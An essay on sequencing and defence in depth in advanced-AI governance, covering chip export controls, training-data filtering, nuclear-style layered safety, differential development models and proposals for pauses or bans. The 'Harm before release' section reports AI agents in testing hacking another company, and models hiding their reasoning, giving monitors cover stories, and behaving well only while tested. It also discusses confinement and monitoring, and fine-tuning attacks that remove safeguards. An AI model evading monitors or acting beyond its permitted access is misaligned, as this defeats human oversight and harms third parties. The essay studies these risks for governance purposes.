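# Early or late intervention in the governance of advanced AI: sequencing and defence in depth

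## What early, late and layered mean in governing AI

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules, technical standards and public institutions that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it now concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of these models into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as upheaval in labour markets. Disputes about early and late action mostly concern the worst forms of malicious use and malfunction, such as a pathogen that someone designs with a model's help, or AI systems that escape human control.

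People who take those outcomes seriously disagree about where to put their effort. Some want the strongest controls early, because they expect later ones to arrive after the damage. Others expect any single control to fail at some point, so they prefer several, one behind another. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because people use "early" to mean two different things. Distinguishing the two meanings requires laying out the places where a control can act.

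### The chain from chips to recovery

The chain begins with hardware. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the US government restricts who may buy them. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued an interim rule aimed at a gap in those restrictions. The worry was that China and other countries could rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia instead of importing the chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Such a control mainly affects future sales.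 In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences, but let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the advanced hardware they already had.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied filtering to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so that anyone can run or alter the models and nobody can recall them. Filtering worked better when combined with circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing as it heads towards harmful output. Models trained with both also withstood attacks that put worked examples into the prompt.

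Research is harder to restrict, and governments can steer it with funding as well as rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that safeguard societal systems.

The next interventions are decisions inside the company. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set what they may do with a model according to its capabilities. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company must halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards and security reach a set standard. Critical capabilities are those that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. This requirement is a gate, a single decision point that a system must pass, in this case before development may continue. Meta's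 framework has a gate at release, where Meta undertakes to withhold any model that it rates as "high" risk. These commitments are voluntary, and at the time of the assessment no standardised external audit existed to check them.

Internal use is the stage between training and release, when staff use a model inside the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues include no separate entry for internal use in their list of general mitigation practices. The closest entry is access control, which restricts access to a model and its data according to each person's role.

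After release, governments can regulate what people do with a model. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses. Some late controls don't apply to AI itself. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders and refuse to make dangerous sequences, whether or not a model helped design them. If an attack happens anyway, emergency teams trace contacts and quarantine people who were exposed, or disconnect infected computers from the network. Recovery relies on stockpiled vaccines or offline backups.

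Upstream controls act near the start of this chain, on chips, training data and training runs. Downstream controls act nearer the harm and include rules on use, DNA screening, software patching and emergency response.

The chain is a simplification, and some people distrust it. Supporters of controls on models argue that action at training and release can prevent many downstream misuses at once. Critics writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute object that harm seldom results directly from one component. One of their examples is Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. This is a fair warning against assuming that a repair at one link protects everything below it, but the chain is still useful for identifying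 where a given measure acts.

### Two senses of "early"

A measure can be early because someone takes it soon, or because it acts far back in the chain of events leading to harm. For a single model the two coincide, since developers train it before they release it, and they release it before the public can misuse it. Software engineers rely on this when they "shift left", which means dealing with security during design instead of just before launch. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommend that AI developers do the same.

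A government deals with new models over many years, and it can set up a control at any link in the chain in any year. A control can therefore be early or late in the chain and, independently, early or late in time, and all four combinations exist.

| | Early in time: people act now | Late in time: people act when dangerous systems are near or already here |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | Export licences for advanced chips; filtering of training data | A halt to training runs |
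| **Downstream** | Stronger hospitals; vaccine stockpiles | Emergency software patches; quarantine during an outbreak |

Strengthening hospitals now is early in time but downstream, while a halt to training that governments call only when dangerous systems are near is late but upstream. Someone who says "we must act early" could be asking for hospitals or for chip limits, and an argument for one may not support the other.

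The two senses of "early" also need different evidence. The case for acting upstream depends on how few suppliers or developers a control has to reach, and whether anyone can recall what gets past it. The case for acting soon depends on how long a measure takes to build and how much more people will know if they wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, an older puzzle in technology policy.

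### Three reasons for wanting a technology later

Many people in this debate also want to delay some dangerous advance. There are three possible reasons for wanting this, and they call for different policies.

One is ordering, where people may want a technology to come after a specific development that makes it safer. For example, they may hope that reliable DNA screening will exist before cheap benchtop DNA printers do. The date itself doesn't matter here. If screening were equally likely to come first either way, printers in five years would be no worse than printers in fifty. Delay helps only by making the protection more likely to arrive first, and speeding up the protection has the same effect.

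Another reason is gradualness, the wish for a technology to arrive in many small steps instead of a few large jumps. Small steps give people more chances to notice danger coming. They also give safety researchers more time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, instead of having to guess what those will look like. A technology that arrives late may still arrive all at once if chips and algorithms pile up unused during a long delay, creating an overhang.

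Distance from now is a broader reason. More years give more time for protective work already under way, such as research, new institutions and slow changes in what people regard as acceptable, and nobody has to pick the crucial protection in advance. Distance is therefore a less targeted aim than ordering, but also less brittle, because a plan built on ordering fails if its authors chose the wrong protection.

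Of these reasons, only ordering makes governance a sequencing problem in the strict sense, because a plan that delivers every right measure in the wrong order can still end in disaster. Gradualness does so in part, because small steps leave time for a warning and a response before the next step. Distance does not, because someone who only wants more years may not care in what order the benefits of those years arrive. Ordering strictly concerns only technologies, but in governance it makes sense to extend it to laws and institutions, so long as people can name in advance which law they need and which capability it must precede.

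### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The language of layers comes largely from nuclear power. Reactor designers began by placing several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, then realised that the barriers themselves needed protection. The fullest early statement of what grew out of this is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the work of an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

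1. cautious design and high-quality construction, to prevent abnormal operation;
2. control and surveillance systems, to catch abnormal operation when it occurs;
3. engineered safety systems, for the accidents that the designers planned for;
4. accident management, for severe conditions beyond those plans;
5. emergency response outside the plant, after a release of radioactive material.

Early versions of nuclear defence in depth generally had only three levels, ending with the engineered safety systems. Engineers added accident management and off-site response as they studied severe accidents and learned from the disasters at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The downstream levels were thus also the last to be added. All five levels remain in use, as the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) shows.

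Three of the rules in the 1996 document bear on AI. The first is that prevention has priority, because a plant outside its normal state behaves less predictably, which generally makes limiting damage less effective than avoiding it. The second is that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. The third is that the layers should be independent, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. Where independence isn't possible, as with the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, engineers add earlier precautions in the choice of materials, design margins, inspections and site.

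The 2011 Fukushima disaster shows why independence matters. The plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries. Ee and colleagues recount that the tsunami disabled several of these at once, and that the owner could have prevented this by waterproofing some of them or moving them to higher ground. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), among other work, examines whether AI safety techniques share weaknesses in the same way.

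The best-known picture of layered defence is the Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, traces it to a 1987 pub conversation between James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee later suggested the comparison with cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, made the model famous. Each defence in a hospital or an aircraft is like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

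Reason's article also traced the holes to two causes, which people who borrow the picture tend to leave out. Active failures are the slips and violations of people at the scene, and their particular form is often hard to foresee. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system, sometimes years before anything goes wrong, and safety staff can find and fix them in advance. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed, and he wanted both to improve the defences and to drain the swamps. The model that people most often cite in favour of layers therefore also contains an argument for early action.

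Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth for AI as a combination of independent technical, organisational and societal measures applied at different stages of development and use. They compare it to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce a risk that none of them removes alone. They consider it suited to accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but say it may do less against systemic risks. Ee and colleagues add reasons for caution about the nuclear parallel. Reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs, their accidents follow a fairly standard course, and operators can shut a plant down into a safe state. AI systems change quickly and fail in many ways. Engineers also find it much harder to estimate how often a software safeguard will fail than how often a pump or valve will, so the principle of independent layers transfers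 from reactors to AI better than numerical failure estimates do.

### Two questions and five positions

The dispute contains two questions that people often confuse. One, the sequencing question, is how much the chance of catastrophe depends on the order in which protections and dangerous capabilities arrive, assuming that society will eventually adopt a given set of protections. If the order matters little, the only harm from adopting a measure late is what happens in the meantime, but if it matters a great deal, some mistakes cannot be undone.

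The question about defence in depth is whether a fixed amount of effort reduces the chance of catastrophe more when people concentrate it on one strong gate near the start of the chain or when they spread it over several weaker layers. The answer depends on how strong a gate anyone could build and on whether the layers fail independently. This question is separate from the one about sequencing, since a person can believe that order matters enormously and still want many layers, as long as people build them in the right order.

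Five positions compete to answer these questions:

- Order decides the risk, so people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones until the protective ones come first, a policy known as differential technological development.
- The strongest controls belong at the source, on chips, training data and training runs, because a capability is hardest to contain once it has spread.
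- Several imperfect layers protect better than any single gate, a claim that one probability model works out for three layers.
- Dangerous capabilities will spread whatever developers do, so the better investment is a society that can withstand and recover from their misuse.
- A slowdown is worth most when dangerous systems are near, so governments should prepare for one now and save it until then.

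## The case that the order of developments decides the risk

The sequencing view took its name from *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to human survival by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). He argued that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least when it needs neither rare materials nor large factories. He thought an imperfect ban was good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could wipe out humanity with others, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild.

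People may still be able to influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which one comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which prioritises beneficial technologies that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, he wanted defences in use before many independent powers could obtain the weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban that only delays a technology can be part of the same strategy, just as door locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

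*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. It considers a whole portfolio of technologies and examines how changing their relative timing could reduce a specific risk, whereas most earlier work on responsible innovation had tried to shape one technology at a time. The paper distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology reduces the danger without changing the risky one, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* in effect proposes a substitute for AI: people would forgo uncontrollable general AI and build "Tool AI", which Aguirre thinks could supply almost everything humanity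 wants.

### A model of two arrivals

A simple calculation shows how much a change of pace can affect the risk. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives at a constant rate *a* per year, and protection against it arrives independently at a constant rate *b*. The chance that the technology arrives in a short interval *dt* around time *t*, before the protection does, is *a*·e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*)·*dt*. Integrating over all times gives *a*/(*a* + *b*) as the chance that the technology comes first.

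With equal rates, that chance is 50%. Halving *a* or doubling *b* cuts it to 33%. Slowing both by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so someone who cares only about order has no reason to favour a general slowdown of research.

Most people should also care how long they would go without protection. If the danger arrives first, the protection is on average another 1/*b* years away. If the protection arrives first, the unprotected time is zero. The expected unprotected time is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*) multiplied by 1/*b*. The table starts from rates of 0.1 a year, or an average wait of ten years for each technology.

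| Change of pace | Chance that the danger comes first | Average unprotected time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 years |
| Danger at half speed | 33% | 3.3 years |
| Protection at double speed | 33% | 1.7 years |
| Both at half speed | 50% | 10 years |

If the danger does its damage gradually, speeding up the protection is the better policy, and a general slowdown does harm. But when the danger could destroy everything on the day it arrives, all that matters is whether the protection arrives first.

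There is also a practical reason to speed up protective technology rather than ban dangerous technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that a ban can fail because a single developer misjudges the risk and goes ahead, which becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. But a protective project needs only one willing funder. Sandberg's best example of deliberate acceleration is solar power, where the price of a module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. Sandberg considers the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme poorer guides, because national security rivalries drove both and each took a noticeable share of the US budget.

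### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. Asteroids pose a state risk to humanity for as long as it cannot deflect them. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds in most fields). Hurrying through the transition doesn't reduce a step risk the way leaving a dangerous state early reduces a state risk.

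The distinction helps to explain why Bostrom would prefer methods of controlling superintelligence to come first, then superintelligence, then advanced nanotechnology. In 2002 he had already argued that superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that each transition carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a controlled superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 19%.

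Whole brain emulation, which would run a copy of a human brain as software, is a less clear case. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought emulations would probably make the first transition safer. But people might then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, and he was unsure whether the two together would be safer than going straight to AI.

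Delay also prolongs exposure to state risks. In a hypothetical case, waiting 20 years cuts the step risk of AI from 10% to 5%. If all other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk with the delay is about 7%, so waiting is worthwhile. If they carry a 0.5% chance each year, the total is about 14%, so going ahead would be safer. Bostrom judged state risks to be low compared with the step risk of AI, which was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. His 2026 model of the trade-off usually favours delays of months or single-digit years, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

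In the reading-group guide, Kenzi Amodei objects to his judgement. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a star's formation and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, it is probably not a takeover by an AI that colonises space, because such an AI would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. Dangers that strike before superintelligence would then be greater than they appear, and delay would do more harm. The argument is too speculative to settle much, because nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin, and that step alone could explain why astronomers see no such civilisation.

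### When order matters

The order in which technologies arrive matters when one is safe only if another is already in place, though many could arrive in either order without much consequence. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A fully developed quantum computer could crack nearly all the encryption now in use, so anyone who wants to keep a secret needs quantum-safe encryption beforehand. Engineers understand the threat and know roughly what would stop it, and they can build the replacement without first building a quantum computer.

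It also matters whether people can undo a step. Sandberg suggests that vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the pandemics that European ships brought to the New World. Their later invention could not help those who had already died. Clean energy arrived long after coal, but it still helps because each tonne of fossil fuel left in the ground avoids some further damage. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore find that their approach can be useful even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

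A third reason is that whatever arrives first can shape what follows. An early technology attracts investment and users, sets standards and influences the laws that later technologies must fit. Safety features work less well when engineers add them to a finished system. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s, but the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

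Advanced AI plausibly meets all these conditions if the worst fears about it are right. People cannot safely use a superintelligence without some way to control it, they might not be able to switch it off, and it could determine much of what happens afterwards. Someone who expects AI systems to remain correctable has much less reason to worry about the order of developments.

### A plan with three phases

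*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, turns this reasoning into a timetable:

- Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws and institutions that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not break the restrictions.
- Phase 2, "Flourishing", uses the time gained to develop a science of intelligence and AI systems that engineers can design to be safe.

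The phases are in this order because each makes the next possible. Scientists need time to work out how to control powerful AI, and national restrictions are unlikely to last for 20 years if other countries ignore them. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists measures for countries to adopt immediately, including bans on the deliberate development of superintelligence and on automated AI research, and a licensing system.

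The plan's weakness is that its hardest political step comes first. *Note 1* (2024), a short critique, describes the conditions for safety as costly and the measures needed to meet them as probably unpopular. Those conditions include a ban on AIs that improve other AIs and a limit on how generally intelligent a system may be. If governments refuse Phase 0, the later phases will not have the time they need. Rivalry makes refusal more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A fixed order is therefore easier to keep between states that are not bitter enemies.

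### Can safety research come first?

The arrival model assumes that protection advances independently of the danger. This is doubtful for AI, because researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that no delay is necessary or desirable. Agar counts the control of AI among the problems that engineers can reasonably expect to solve by continuing their present work, such as extending the range of electric cars. Agar expects the first machines that act on their own to be clumsy, so that people will notice bad behaviour and correct it before the machines become capable of much harm. On this view, delaying progress in AI would also delay learning how to control it.

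The model can account for part of this. Suppose that half of the protection's pace depends on studying the dangerous systems and slows in step with them. Halving *a* then also reduces *b* by a quarter, and the chance that the danger comes first is 40% instead of 33%. If all of the protection's pace depends on the dangerous systems, the slowdown leaves the chance at 50%. Agar is right that dependence weakens the case for delay, but it removes the case only if safety researchers can do nothing useful with existing systems.

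Lessons from clumsy systems also won't necessarily carry over to capable ones. Correcting a robot's visible mistakes, for example, teaches an engineer little about a system that can conceal its intentions. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives several reasons why AI systems might become harder to align (to make reliably do what people intend) as they improve. They may act more independently and get better at pursuing hidden plans, and they will have options they never encountered in training.

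Nielsen accepts that AI companies may have to build better systems to make progress on alignment. But building those systems also spreads knowledge of how to make capable AI, and not everyone who uses that knowledge will care about alignment. A company can therefore align its own model and still leave the world less safe.

Agar's expectation of a solution also looks less secure now that people can examine the companies' plans. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, said in a 2026 interview with Reed that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects superintelligence in two to three years. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that, given this kind of uncertainty, even people who doubt that a slowdown will be necessary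 should want humanity to have the option, which the essay calls "building the brakes".

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a staged plan that tries to use the dependence between safety and capability. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China would first agree on a way to inspect each other's data centres, then gradually raise a shared ceiling on what AI systems may do. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most gifted humans and put those systems to work on alignment. Alexander explains that safety at this stage would rest mainly on confining the systems to secure data centres under constant monitoring. Confinement would not hold a superintelligence, so building one would have to wait until alignment was solved.

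This is a better answer to Agar than a complete halt, because researchers would get capable systems to study before they had to face the most dangerous ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement described the aim as slowing AI just enough for alignment research to outpace AI research in general, which is the logic of the arrival model. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, also defended delay more broadly, arguing that it gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence poses.

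The plan is not meant to cause an indefinite delay, however. Alexander worries first that the agreement would collapse, as nuclear arms treaties have. Either country might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could be enough to build a dangerous military AI after somewhat more than a decade. Other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue to accumulate during the delay.

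### Technologies that both protect and threaten

Differential development requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Nielsen doubts that they can do so reliably. A country with a missile shield, which looks defensive, may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack looks offensive but is meant to deter one. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments a way to influence their thoughts. Even a vaccine can become a weapon if its owner denies it to an enemy. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often call the answer in such a case obvious but disagree with one another about what it is.

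In the arrival model, a discovery that speeds up the danger and the protection equally does not change the odds that the protection arrives first, even if its funder believed it was purely protective. This is a serious problem for AI, where a better understanding of how models work could help people both control them and build more capable ones.

Nielsen does not dismiss the distinction. Flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and the difficulty lies mainly with the long-run effects of new technologies. Sandberg adds that people can anticipate a danger more easily when it comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. A protective technology is likewise easier to judge when it acts directly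 on the problem, so better screening of DNA orders is easier to judge than general advances in biotechnology.

Another response is to build the distinction into the technology itself. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could make technologies that operate only when someone is using them for defence. That might work for some devices, but it is hard to see how it could work for ideas, which people can take from one project and use in another. It therefore makes sense for funders to assess a particular project with a particular use. Even then, Nielsen's advice to have independent people regularly reassess such judgements applies.

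### Who knows the right order?

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed early, partly to protect people from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and suggests that opinions may depend on which danger people happen to be discussing. Nielsen also disputes Bostrom's reasoning, since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make nanotechnology more dangerous. Governments also misjudge the effects of research. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design a stealth bomber.

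The strategy can help even if forecasters are sometimes wrong. Suppose that the danger and the protection start with equal rates, and a funder doubles the rate of whichever technology it believes to be protective. If it is right, the chance that the danger comes first falls from 50% to 33%. If it has mistaken the danger for the protection, the chance rises to 67%. The gain and the loss are the same size, so the policy reduces the risk on average as long as the funder is right more often than wrong. That condition is easy to meet for DNA screening, but it isn't clear that anyone can meet it for a question such as whether brain emulation should precede AI.

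Nielsen considers giving up on long-range forecasts and instead responding to problems as they become imminent or well understood. This approach is at its best in a case like aviation. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The passengers bore the risk, the crashes were impossible to ignore, and the industry survived to correct its mistakes. Nielsen finds that people respond much less well when harms are slow, hard to measure or fall on third parties. It is worse still when a harm leaves nobody able to correct it, and a doubtful forecast may then be all that anyone has to act on.

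## The case for controls at the source

People who restrict chips or training runs don't have to forecast which danger will arrive first. One training run can produce a model that helps with both cyberattacks and pathogens, and preventing that run avoids both risks from that model. Upstream controls therefore appeal to people who doubt that anyone can work out the right order in which to develop technologies.

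### Chips as a bottleneck

Developers need computing power, data and algorithms to train a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture and deliver. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for governing AI through chips on four properties:

- Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that consumes a great deal of power.
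- Suppliers can exclude particular users by refusing to sell them chips.
- Officials can measure computing power, and developers can report it in a form that others can verify.
- A few firms dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest patterns on a chip.

Governments that oversee these firms can see who is building advanced AI and influence who gets to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. There is no such bottleneck downstream. To withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks, a country has to rely on every hospital, utility and software supplier to repair its own systems.

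### Twenty routes and one gate

Controlling a bottleneck is more valuable when many routes to harm lie beyond it. Suppose a dangerous model opens twenty separate routes to catastrophe and someone tries all of them. If each route has its own defence, and each defence independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Suppose governments rely instead on a single gate, which is meant to stop anyone from training the model but fails 10% of the time. The gate fails twice as often as any one of the defences, yet the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. The twenty defences would do as well only if each failed about 0.5% of the time.

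Governments can also use both. Catastrophe then requires both the gate and at least one defence to fail. If these failures are independent, the chance is 0.10 × 0.64, or 6.4%.

| Protection | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Twenty defences that each fail 5% of the time | 64% |
| One gate that fails 10% of the time | 10% |
| That gate and the twenty defences | 6.4% |
| A gate that fails half the time and the twenty defences | 32% |

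The gate reduces risk more than the scattered defences do, but adding those defences removes more than a third of the risk that the gate leaves. Even a gate that works only half the time is worth having, because it halves the risk that the defences leave.

These figures assume that every route passes through the gate. If five of the twenty do not, perhaps because attackers can use a model from a country without such a gate, the chance of catastrophe with both kinds of protection rises from 6.4% to about 27%. Most of that risk comes from the five unguarded routes. The case for a single gate therefore depends on how many routes it covers as well as how often it fails.

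### What release makes permanent

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. It can do none of this once other people have copies of the weights, and those people can also train the safeguards away. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků's essay for the Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost of removing them at as little as $200. This can happen even if the developer never chooses to release the model, because someone may steal the weights or leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

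Downstream defences then have to work for as long as the copies remain useful to an attacker. A defence with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years. People can improve their defences over that time, but attackers can also find better ways to use the model.

Closed models seem safer than open ones, but only as long as the company keeps the weights secure. Filtering the training data to remove dangerous material could give more lasting protection, because anyone who stole or downloaded the model would have no dangerous knowledge to extract from it.

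### Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested how durable such filtering is. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology.

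The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed to about 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

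The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original four-choice test just by picking the longest answer, so they used a harder version in which the models rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

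They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for as many as 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred. Further training on ordinary text quickly undid circuit-breaking but did not restore the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

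Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who could do that could probably continue for longer. Finding suitable text may be a more serious obstacle. Preparing the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and the material for a real weapon might be much harder to collect.

Filtering could not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When given the abstract of a biology paper and a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but every defence failed against an attack that combined further training with supplied text. This matters somewhat less when the information is easy to find, because an attacker could look it up without the model.

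The technique also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. The biology models were small, handled only text and performed worse than the best open models of their size. A far more capable model might work out the missing facts from the biology that remained. The experiment is good evidence that developers can keep a well-defined body of knowledge out of an open-weight model, but the technique offers little help against a system that is dangerous because of its general ability.

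### Harm before release

Many safety policies focus on testing a model before its release, which is too late if the model does harm during the tests. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

Janků gives other reasons for acting earlier. Tests may miss a capability that appears only when developers connect a model to tools or train it further. A sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Companies might also create dangerous models by accident, or deliberately to study them, and then fail to keep them secure. Competition makes all of this worse. Janků recalls that Uber's engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018, because they worried the brake would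 make the car look overcautious beside its rivals.

Janků therefore proposes that governments regulate AI before development. They would define which systems are too risky to build, perhaps including some that plan over long periods, and require developers to guarantee safety before they start building. Testing before release would continue. But nobody can test a model that doesn't yet exist, so a regulator would have to judge it by its planned size, data and training method, which only roughly indicate what it will be able to do.

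Events in 2026 have nonetheless strengthened the argument. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a cover story, much as Janków's argument about testing would suggest.

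Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. The sources are anonymous, which makes the severity of the problems hard to judge, but the spokesperson's reply supports the view that controls at release are not enough.

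Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has reached a similar conclusion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's global ban

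The most far-reaching upstream proposal is a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction, whoever built it. They see the race between countries as suicidal rather than as a route to military dominance.

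In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky had earlier called for a shutdown of all large chip clusters and training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He also wanted a limit on the computation anyone could use for training, to be lowered as algorithms improved. He has dismissed anything less than an effective shutdown treaty as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

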